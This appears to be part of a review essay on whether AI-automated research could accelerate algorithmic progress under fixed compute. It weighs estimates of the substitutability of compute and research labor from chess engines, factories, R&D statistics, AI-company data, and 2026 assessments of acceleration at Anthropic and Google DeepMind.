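
### Searching for unknown improvements

Most programmers build something a customer has asked for, such as a payroll system, and can build one for the next customer in much the same way. AI researchers do not know in advance which improvements exist, and finding the same one twice adds nothing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times.

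Improvements can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the compute needed fell by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Extra labor should therefore lose value faster in AI research than in programming. Forethought adds that fixed hardware could speed up this decline. As computers grew more powerful, researchers could look for the easiest improvements at each new scale, but with fixed hardware they would have to keep searching at the same scale.

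### Returns in chess engines, logic solvers and other algorithms

Research on other algorithms is more like AI research than ordinary programming is, because it too is a search for unknown improvements. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) estimates the returns to this research using the law of innovation described earlier. Those returns are r = λ/(1 − φ), so r is lower if improvements get harder to find more quickly. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research eventually doubles efficiency twice.

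Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted its playing strength into efficiency by asking how much extra computing an older version would need to play equally well. An improvement of about 99 rating points counts as a doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024. For the research input, they counted the tests that contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing system.

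The estimate of r for chess is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth of efficiency (55% a year) by the growth of testing (23%) gives 2.4, almost three times as much. That shortcut works when efficiency and research have been growing together for a long time, and here they had not. Much of Stockfish's progress also came in a jump in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

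For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of experiments rather than the number of people. They estimate λ at about 0.39, which means that doubling the number of experiments speeds up progress by about 31%. We cannot tell from this data how much faster Stockfish would have improved with more programmers and the same number of experiments. People may also have run more experiments when progress looked promising, which would distort the estimate.

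For four other fields, the researchers had only one figure for the average rate of progress and used the number of people publishing papers as the input. SAT solvers look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan within a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error, and is more efficient when it needs fewer trials.

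| Field | Period | Pace of efficiency gains | Research input | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests run | 0.8 | About 0.6–1.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | Doubling every 9 months | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | Doubling every 11 months | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | Doubling every 2 years | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
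| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | Doubling every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The range for chess assumes a normal distribution around the estimate. The other ranges each start from very broad assumptions about r and narrow them using a single observation. They do not account for the possibility that the number of authors is a poor measure of research, or that the law itself is wrong. The SAT figure is especially weak. Its source reported only that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips.

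None of these values says directly whether AI research would accelerate with fixed hardware. In a Cobb–Douglas function, only labor grows, so r multiplied by labor's weight must exceed 1. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labor, r must be above 1.8. With a weight of one-third, it must be above 3. But if better algorithms make useful experiments cheaper in the same proportion, an r above 1 is enough. The dispute over near-frontier experiments therefore decides how high r has to be. (Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already allows for fixed compute. Under the definition used here, their values give 2.4.)

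Counting only authors also credits people with progress that came from faster computers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates for an AI company equivalent to yearly increases of about 3.7-fold in compute, 2.3-fold in labor and threefold in software efficiency. If labor were the only input, r would be about 1.3. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, total research input grew faster, which lowers r to about 0.95. When compute is fixed, r must be multiplied by labor's weight of one-third, which leaves about 0.3, far too low for acceleration.

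Forethought makes a smaller adjustment. It estimates r at 1 to 4 for AI software in recent conditions, and lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware. The higher range partly reflects a judgment that efficiency figures miss many new capabilities. Epoch AI guesses in a review that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, not threefold. This faster progress would roughly double r if all of it came from research, but some probably came from larger training runs.

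### Hardware and software improving at similar rates

Tamay Besiroglu has observed that software efficiency and hardware have often improved at similar rates, both before and after the rise of deep learning, and in fields outside AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a direct comparison for SAT solvers. Solvers from 2019 running on computers from around 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019.

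Besiroglu regards the matching rates of algorithmic and hardware progress as evidence that the inputs are complements. If researchers found better algorithms by thought alone, there would be little reason to expect the rates to match in one field after another. The match makes more sense if researchers need faster machines to test their ideas, or to reach the larger problems where better algorithms make a difference. In ordinary programming, however, computing power grew far faster than output per programmer. Computing may therefore matter more to research on algorithms than it did to programming, although efficiency gains and increases in the amount of software written are different kinds of output.

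The matching rates could have other explanations. A field that attracts money can hire more researchers and buy more computers at the same time. A Cobb–Douglas function can also produce matching rates, so the match does not establish that σ is below 1.

Software progress also matches hardware progress only loosely. Linear programming algorithms took about three times as long to double in efficiency as hardware did under Moore's law. Forethought cites a survey of many kinds of algorithms in which nearly half hardly improved on large problems, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues compare a 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for algorithms. Software progress there looks similar to hardware progress only when hardware progress includes companies' growing spending on chips.

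Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also find that OpenAI's research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the METR time horizon of its models in recent years. Their main model assumes that compute is the only input to better algorithms, so halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of the time horizon. But OpenAI's staff was also growing, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. In a version of the model that includes labor, halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. The two versions would differ much more if AI multiplied research labor while compute stayed fixed, which did not happen in any of the years the researchers studied.

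## Elasticity estimates from industry, research statistics and AI companies

Economists need data in which one input became cheaper or more plentiful relative to the other to estimate σ. They have found such data in factories, national research statistics and the records of AI companies. Their estimates range from about zero to 2.6. Most estimates below 1 come from settings where "capital" includes little computing. A study of four AI companies produced estimates both above and below 1.

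### Factories

The manufacturing figure of 0.7 that Epoch AI borrowed comes from the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. Wages differ across the United States, while machinery costs about the same everywhere, so plants in high-wage areas have more reason to use machines in place of workers. Oberfield and Raval estimated how easily plants can make that switch from how much more machinery the high-wage plants use. They also accounted for business moving between plants, because an industry saves labor when plants that need little of it take business from the others.

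This is good evidence about factories, but local wages differ by far less than a factor of ten, and factory machines have little in common with a cluster of AI chips. The figure is also at the high end for industry. Jones and Tonetti cite a later version of the study that gives 0.5 to 0.7, another recent paper that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and literature surveys with a typical median of about 0.5. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labor could at most double output if σ were 0.5, whereas Epoch AI's choice implies a roughly sixfold limit.

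### Research across the US economy

Research might combine people and equipment differently than factories do. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk) estimates σ for US research from 1968 to 2019, using yearly changes in wages, interest rates and the amounts of research capital and labor. It measures output by the number of new patent applications. Its research workers include dentists and pharmacists as well as scientists, engineers and programmers, because the surveys it uses record people's occupations and not whether they do research.

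Growiec and colleagues put σ at 0.7 to 0.8. They think ideas have seemed harder to find partly because researchers have had too little equipment. The estimate depends on how they let capital's productivity change over time. σ is 0.76 or 0.79 when capital's productivity can rise and fall in waves, 0.74 when the productivity of both inputs grows at a constant rate, 0.99 when that growth can gradually speed up or slow down, and 2.5 when only labor's productivity changes in this way. They prefer the version with waves because it fits the data much better, but such a flexible pattern could also absorb some of the variation that σ should explain.

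Growiec and colleagues measure "research capital" by adding up each year's investment in research and development, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis reports it, and subtracting 15% a year for depreciation. The Bureau treats research itself as the investment and values it at cost, which includes researchers' pay. Much of the measured capital is therefore past labor, although the term suggests laboratories and computers, and the paper mentions the Large Hadron Collider and researchers' computing facilities.

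Computing makes up only a small part of non-labor research spending. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, puts labor at about two-thirds of research spending and notes that much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials. What is left covers microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes as well as computers. At OpenAI in 2024, by contrast, research compute cost about $1 billion and salaries about $700 million, according to The Information, so compute was 59% of the two combined.

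Research capital per worker also changed little, rising only about 1.8-fold from 1968 to 2014 as capital grew 3.4% a year and labor 2.1%. An estimate from such a narrow range is weak evidence of what would happen if AI multiplied research labor a thousandfold.

Benjamin Jones uses a lower figure, σ = 0.5, based on his earlier study with Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found a ρ of about −1 for the median field. However, they compared teams of different people, so their result describes how well one researcher's contribution can make up for another's. Applying it to compute also requires assuming that machines combine with people in the same way that people combine with each other.

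To support a low value for machines too, Jones points out that a computer takes a minute to invert a large matrix for a regression, which would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Economics has not sped up by nearly that much. This argument has the same weakness as the programming record, because it shows only that extra computing adds little once computing is plentiful.

With σ = 0.5 and a third of spending going to machines, infinitely capable machines would make research only 2.25 times as fast if people kept all their present tasks. If the machines also took over a quarter of those tasks, research would be 4 times as fast, and at 90% it would be 225 times as fast. Jones concludes that the share of research AI can perform matters more than how well it performs that share. Compute for experiments would be one of the remaining limits on research speed.

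### Past automation and weak links

Charles Jones and Tonetti ask how much past automation contributed to economic growth. In their model, a machine can fully replace a worker on a given task, but the tasks are complements, with an assumed σ of 0.5. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than workers.

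For US private business since 1950, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. In the sector that contains software publishing, the gap was at least 7 points a year from 1987 to 2017. Yet that sector's output for a given amount of labor and capital grew by only 1.8% a year, because the tasks that people still performed were "weak links" that held it back. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1987, the sector would have lost about 95% of this growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

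The 95% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when firms had automated them, and they describe their numbers as very preliminary. If automation was half as fast as estimated, the loss for the software sector would fall to 16%. They also assumed that σ is 0.5 rather than estimating it from this history. Raising σ to 0.75 would more than double the loss, and lowering it to 0.25 would cut the loss to 42%.

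They also calculate what would happen if AI made some part of the economy infinitely productive. If that part now accounts for a share s of costs, then:

maximum growth in total output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. With σ = 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise total output by 2%, and with σ = 0.75, by 6%. If AI made all cognitive work infinitely productive, and that work is assumed to be a third of the economy, output would rise by 50% with σ = 0.5 and to 3.4 times its current level with σ = 0.75. These limits assume that other work stays as it is. A company that automated its own research would change a much larger share of its costs.

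Some of Jones and Tonetti's evidence comes from computing. The share of US business income paid to owners of information technology rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing grew enormously. They write that a σ below 1 predicts this pattern.

The fall was small, however. Computation became about a hundred times cheaper after 2000. If σ were 0.5, the relation between prices and spending used earlier for programmers' computers implies that spending on computing would have fallen tenfold relative to all other spending, to less than 0.5% of income. The actual fall implies a σ of about 0.92, or 0.84 if information technology as a whole became only ten times cheaper.

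These values are higher than the 0.5 in the model partly because businesses kept finding new tasks for computers. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the elasticity between capital and labor is higher when firms can change which tasks they automate. The higher figure suits a forecast over decades. During a rapid software intelligence explosion, a company might have less time to reorganize its work, although Davidson expects AI systems to reorganize it very quickly.

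### Four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the inputs of AI companies. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs should use more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. They regressed compute per employee on relative prices, comparing each company with itself over time so that lasting differences between companies would not affect the result.

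They assembled 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of the figures are much better than others:

- Headcount comes from the business database PitchBook and includes staff who do no research.
- Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The rest come from sources such as job postings and salary websites.
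- The price of compute is the cost of renting the chips each company probably used, adjusted for their speed.
- Training compute comes from Epoch AI's records of notable models.
- Research compute is simply a third of training compute in every year, because The Information reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

The regression gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and cognitive labor strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, reasoning that useful experiments grow in size along with the largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which would make the two almost perfect complements. They repeated both estimates in several ways.

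| Version of the analysis | Company-years | σ with research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Relative prices predicted from local wages | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

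Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in all the cases they tried, but one case is an exception. When they calculate compute prices differently, the estimate for research compute falls from above 1 to 0.89. Its margin of error includes 1, so it does not show that the inputs are complements, but it does show that the evidence for substitutes depends on how compute prices are calculated.

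### Why one added variable reverses the answer

The two regressions differ by a single term. If K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage, p is the price of compute and T is training compute, the version with near-frontier experiments is:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T

The version with research compute leaves out the last term. Training compute matters because it changes the price of an experiment. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and the company hires five times as many people and uses 2,000 times as much compute for both research and training. Compute per employee then rises 400-fold, which implies a σ of 2.6.

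But a near-frontier experiment now needs 2,000 times as much compute as before, so it costs 200 times as much. The company can afford the same number of these experiments but has five times as many employees, so experiments per employee have fallen to a fifth. That fall, after a 200-fold price rise, implies a σ of only 0.3. The same purchases therefore imply a much higher σ if the input is measured as compute rather than as near-frontier experiments.

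This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, so only headcount can alter the number of experiments per employee. The estimate of −0.10 means that companies with a given amount of training compute had roughly the same headcount whatever the relative price of compute. The data do not show whether companies ran more or fewer large experiments.

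Either estimate would be affected if the ratio changed over time, but not if it was wrong by the same factor every year. If research compute in the example had grown ten times faster than training compute, the σ for near-frontier experiments would be −0.13 instead of 0.3. If it had grown ten times more slowly, σ would be 0.74, close to the manufacturing figure. The true ratio is uncertain even for a single year. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would put the other uses at about nine times the compute of the final runs, instead of a third of it.

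A negative σ would mean that a company runs more experiments per employee when experiments become more expensive, which no cost-minimizing company would do. Even if experiments and employees were perfect complements, the company would only keep their ratio fixed, which corresponds to σ = 0. A negative estimate therefore indicates noise, poor data or a change that the model omits, such as research coming to need more compute for other reasons. The 95% range for the main estimate, which allows for errors in the data, runs from about −0.9 to 0.7, so it barely includes the manufacturing figure.

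Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the result for research compute. They argue that if the research compute model were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed σ. This test is weak in their data because their training compute figure is the research compute figure multiplied by three. Adding it could change σ even if the research compute model were correct, unless that model fitted the data perfectly.

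The estimate of 2.58 is probably too high if better algorithms let researchers get more out of each unit of compute in experiments, because the price of effective compute has then fallen further than rental prices have. If algorithms became ten times as efficient in the example above, each employee would have 4,000 times as much effective compute at a hundredth of the price, which implies a σ of 1.8 instead of 2.6. This correction moves the estimate towards 1 but never below it, however large the improvement in algorithms.

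Both estimates assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs. One reader of the study doubted this. The reader guessed that Anthropic would gain about two and a half times as much from a given percentage increase in researchers as from the same percentage increase in compute, even though it spends more on compute. Companies may be unable to hire good researchers quickly, and they may get discounts on large orders of chips. If these conditions changed over the decade, they would distort the estimates of σ in both regressions.

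### Greenblatt's objection to strong complements

Ryan Greenblatt made the earlier estimate that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and research labor 1,000- to 10,000-fold. He argues that if compute and labor were strong complements, one of them should by now have become a hard limit on progress.

The CES function shows how severe this problem is. Suppose labor and compute mattered equally at the start, labor grew 3,000-fold and ρ was −0.4, as in manufacturing. Compute's output elasticity would now be about 0.02, so doubling a company's compute would speed up its research by about 1%, and AI companies would have little reason to compete for chips. If the two inputs matter equally today instead, labor's elasticity would have been about 0.02 at the start, so extra researchers would have been almost useless then. Greenblatt doubts that as well. If the inputs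 mattered equally at the start but ρ was −0.2, compute's elasticity today would be about 0.11, far below his own estimate of 0.45.

He adds that if the inputs are complements, companies should spend a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper, but the opposite seems to have happened. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 comes from the same fact, so the objection and the estimate should not count as separate evidence.

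One reply is that we should expect a large change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price has also changed by orders of magnitude. Unless the two are perfect complements, companies will buy much more of whichever becomes cheaper. This is correct, but it does not explain why compute still seems so valuable after companies have bought so much more of it.

The objection made Davidson more confident that ρ is above −0.2 when the input is total compute, but he thinks it is weaker against the version that uses near-frontier experiments as the input. After adjusting for duplicated work and the lower average quality of a larger workforce, he estimates that effective labor grew only about tenfold. If ρ is −0.4 and labor and experiments started with equal elasticities, the output elasticity of experiments would then have risen from 0.5 to about 0.7, which matches the value implied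 by the Gemini team member's guess. Companies would also have had to spend more and more on compute just to keep the number of experiments steady.

Greenblatt also objects to assuming that the inputs are in balance today. He describes a company with a single slow researcher, Bob, and all the compute of a modern AI company. Someone there could use ρ = −0.4 and equal weights to argue that even billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob. Real companies already make progress much faster than that. Davidson replies that Bob's company would not have equal weights, because Bob could not use the compute he already had and nobody would pay for more. Today's companies pay high salaries and compete for chips, which suggests to Davidson that neither input is close to worthless.

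Greenblatt also imagines an OpenAI staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than people, and the best of whom is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He expects this company to be perhaps ten times slower than the real one. He argues that it would then be surprising if researchers who were ten times faster than today's, and all as good as today's best, did not make progress at least ten times faster.

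The CES function does not have this symmetry. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a tenth of the labor makes progress about 4 times slower, while ten times the labor makes it only 2.4 times faster. A sceptic can therefore accept that the aliens would be slow. Davidson still considers this the best argument against strong complements in the near-frontier version, because that version implies that the aliens would gain almost nothing from extra compute. But they could use it to search automatically through many designs, much as evolution produced intelligence without researchers.

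Greenblatt suggests that the sceptics might still be right under a different kind of formula, in which more compute always speeds up progress but labor can multiply the pace only up to some maximum. Compute could then be a bottleneck even though labor never was. We can't test this idea against the programming record, because programmers were almost never plentiful while computing was scarce.

### Correcting the returns to research for compute

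In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill use a Cobb–Douglas function, which assumes that σ is 1, and take the weight on compute from its share of research spending. That share is 59% in OpenAI's 2024 budget. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and other research costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill use 67%, which leaves labor a weight of one third.

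This weight cuts their estimate of r to about 0.3 when compute is fixed, well below the 1 that acceleration requires. r would still be well below 1 with a different share, at about 0.4 if compute were 59% of spending and about 0.2 if it were 75%. With their central weight, r would reach 1 only if AI software had become more than 30 times as efficient each year, instead of three times. The tenfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI later guessed would give an r of about 0.7.

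Erdil and colleagues, counting only authors, estimated 1.4 for computer vision and 1.6 for reinforcement learning. The same correction lowers both estimates to about 0.5.

Ho and Whitfill point out that their estimate of r could be too low because of the data they used. They measure research inputs at OpenAI, but its researchers also use ideas from universities and other companies. For example, language models use residual connections, which computer vision researchers popularized. If inputs grew more slowly in universities than at OpenAI, total research effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's did, and each unit of effort achieved more than they estimated.

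The correction also holds only if σ is close to 1, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates is. If σ is 2.58, abundant labor would eventually replace compute, and r would need no reduction. If σ is near zero, the supply of experiments would limit progress, which could not keep accelerating at any plausible r. Dividing by three is therefore a compromise between these two cases.

Another problem is that such growth models set no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. They imply that enough copies of Alec Radford would produce unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

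### The proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and propose three kinds of experiment. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and measure how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Another would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would vary algorithms and training data separately to measure how much progress comes from each. They warn that testing ideas at the largest scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

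Later work has addressed parts of this list. Gundlach and colleagues ran an experiment on scale that compared transformers with LSTMs, although the models were small. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, credits better data with much of the progress, but it relies on existing evidence rather than a new experiment.

Varying compute budgets would provide the most direct evidence on σ. Whitfill and Wu planned their own randomized trials in 2025. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still considered the evidence inconclusive and listed randomized trials of labor and compute among the data they wanted.

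Such a trial would have to vary the inputs over a very wide range. With equal weights, ten times the labor raises output 2.4-fold if ρ is −0.4 and 3.2-fold if ρ is 0. Prechelt's data on programmers suggest that individuals differ by more than the gap between these predictions, so a small trial could easily miss the effect. With 1,000 times the labor, the predictions are 4.9-fold and 32-fold, and even a small trial could detect the difference. A company couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could run different numbers of AI researchers with the same compute budget for their experiments. A trial lasting a few weeks would still capture only the short-run response, before the researchers had found better ways to work with scarce compute.

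## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

No one has yet run such a trial, so the closest evidence comes from companies that already use AI for much of their research. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Both companies' compute was growing, so neither case shows what happens when compute stays fixed.

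### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

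METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up by a different amount.

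The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices about which models METR counts and how it analyzes them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier figure was about 1.7, and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. Without those models, the scores could also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate.

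Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos jump, raises the possibility that Anthropic instead inflates its scores by optimizing more heavily for its internal benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further progress harder to measure.

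METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR thinks other causes had more influence in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

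Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. To avoid helping other developers, it redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. These would help most in judging how far labor can replace compute. METR was free to publish its conclusions and to disclose how far they depended on redacted evidence.

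Anthropic's statements were more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had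 observed from current models.

### Google DeepMind's report

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

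DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend. The company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment. That explanation is consistent with the data on coding tools, where a large increase in code produced a much smaller increase in finished software. It would also make sense at a company whose research depends heavily on compute.

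But in an interview a few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed after the October report, or AI may be supplying the extra effort a company needs to keep up its old pace as ideas get harder to find.

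The difference between the two companies is hard to interpret because they use different indexes and because outside evaluators examined Anthropic's acceleration with far more access than the public has to DeepMind's data. If both results are right, widespread use of AI to write code is not enough to accelerate research.

### What Anthropic's staff report

Researchers at Anthropic think AI has helped them much more than the doubled pace suggests. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) cites informal reports from staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Earlier figures were lower, with heavy users reporting a median gain of 2x and a mean of more than 3x, according to a discussion of an Anthropic system card quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. The person quoted suspected that even those numbers were inflated.

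Self-reports of this kind tend to be too high. In the METR (2025) trial described earlier, experienced developers believed AI was making them faster while it slowed them down. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because it was small, framed its questions poorly and offered too few answer options. That review does not cover the 12x figure, but an informal report is unlikely to be more reliable than a survey.

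The amount of code a company produces gives a rough check on its researchers' productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled this relationship using Anthropic's code output. Suppose researchers originally spent half their time on work other than coding, and each useful piece of code requires a fixed amount of that work. Then even instant coding could at most double the output of useful code. If total code output rises much more than that, either AI has also sped up the other work or much of the extra code is less valuable. Code output alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

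### What the gap implies about substitution

If staff are 12 times as productive but models improve only twice as fast, compute may be limiting research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its unredacted version, starts from the doubled pace and estimates how much extra labor it required.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose compute used to contribute one unit of progress a year and better algorithms two. If compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute five to double the total from three to six, which is 2.5 times as much as before. Cotra's own range for this multiple is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

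Cotra then uses a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights on labor and research compute. The pace of progress grows with the square root of labor, so algorithms improve two to three times as fast if labor grows four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra estimates that the gain needed today is about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. That is close to the 12x that staff report.

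The agreement depends on the assumption that σ is 1. An illustrative calculation can instead take the labor gain as given and solve for σ. Let L be the factor by which AI has multiplied labor, and s the factor by which it has sped up the improvement of algorithms, compared with the same amount of research compute and no AI. With equal weights:

s = [0.5 + 0.5L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

| True gain in labor (L) | σ if algorithms improve 2 times as fast | σ if 2.5 times as fast | σ if 3 times as fast |
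|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 6 times | 0.66 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| 4 times | 1 | Perfect substitutes | No value fits |

If staff are right about the 12x gain and algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, σ is 0.69, almost the same as the manufacturing figure Epoch AI borrowed. But if staff overestimate their gain by a factor of two, σ is slightly above 1. When staff exaggerate their gain, compute therefore looks like a tighter bottleneck than it is, because a lot of extra labor appears to have achieved relatively little.

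Other assumptions affect σ nearly as much. The table doesn't account for faster progress using up the easier ideas. Including Cotra's allowance for this raises σ from 0.69 to about 0.9, because the extra labor must have achieved more than the pace alone indicates. With Ho and Whitfill's labor weight of one third instead of one half, the table's 12x and 2.5x give a σ of 1.14.

Compute also grew, and METR's finding about training compute does not show whether research compute grew faster than before. Tadepalli's article on Anthropic attributes much of the company's acceleration to R&D compute. Suppose Anthropic has three times as much research compute as its earlier trend would have given it. In a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, this alone would make algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, and labor would have to grow only about twofold to bring the total speed-up to 2.5-fold. A 12-fold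 gain in labor would then be inconsistent with a 2.5-fold speed-up, because even if labor and compute were perfect complements, at least tripling both would make progress three times as fast.

The doubled pace is therefore compatible with values of σ both above and below 1. Unlike in the older estimates for AI companies, much of the change in labor came from AI rather than hiring. Good measurements of researchers' productivity and research compute would narrow the range of σ considerably.

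### Choosing better experiments

One can look for substitution in how researchers spend compute, instead of inferring it from a company's overall pace. Suppose a team usually has to test five of its ten promising ideas before it finds one that works. With a better judge of ideas, it might need only two tests. It would then make the same discovery with 40% of the compute, and better judgment would have replaced the other 60%. Whitfill and Wu had this kind of substitution in mind when they mentioned better selection of ideas.

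Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew conclusions. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the comparison. For each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute.

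For a company, being 2.3 times as efficient is like having 2.3 times the research compute. Progress would be about 1.45 times as fast with Greenblatt's output elasticity of 0.45, and 1.8 times as fast with the 0.7 that the Gemini team member's guess implies. Good judgment therefore helps most where compute is the tightest bottleneck. These figures assume that the result carries over to a company's real research and that its researchers choose experiments about as well as the experts did.

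*TasteVal* does not give a value for σ, because that would also require knowing how much more cognitive labor the model supplied than the experts. Running the model uses chips too, so a company with fixed hardware would have to subtract that computing from the savings.

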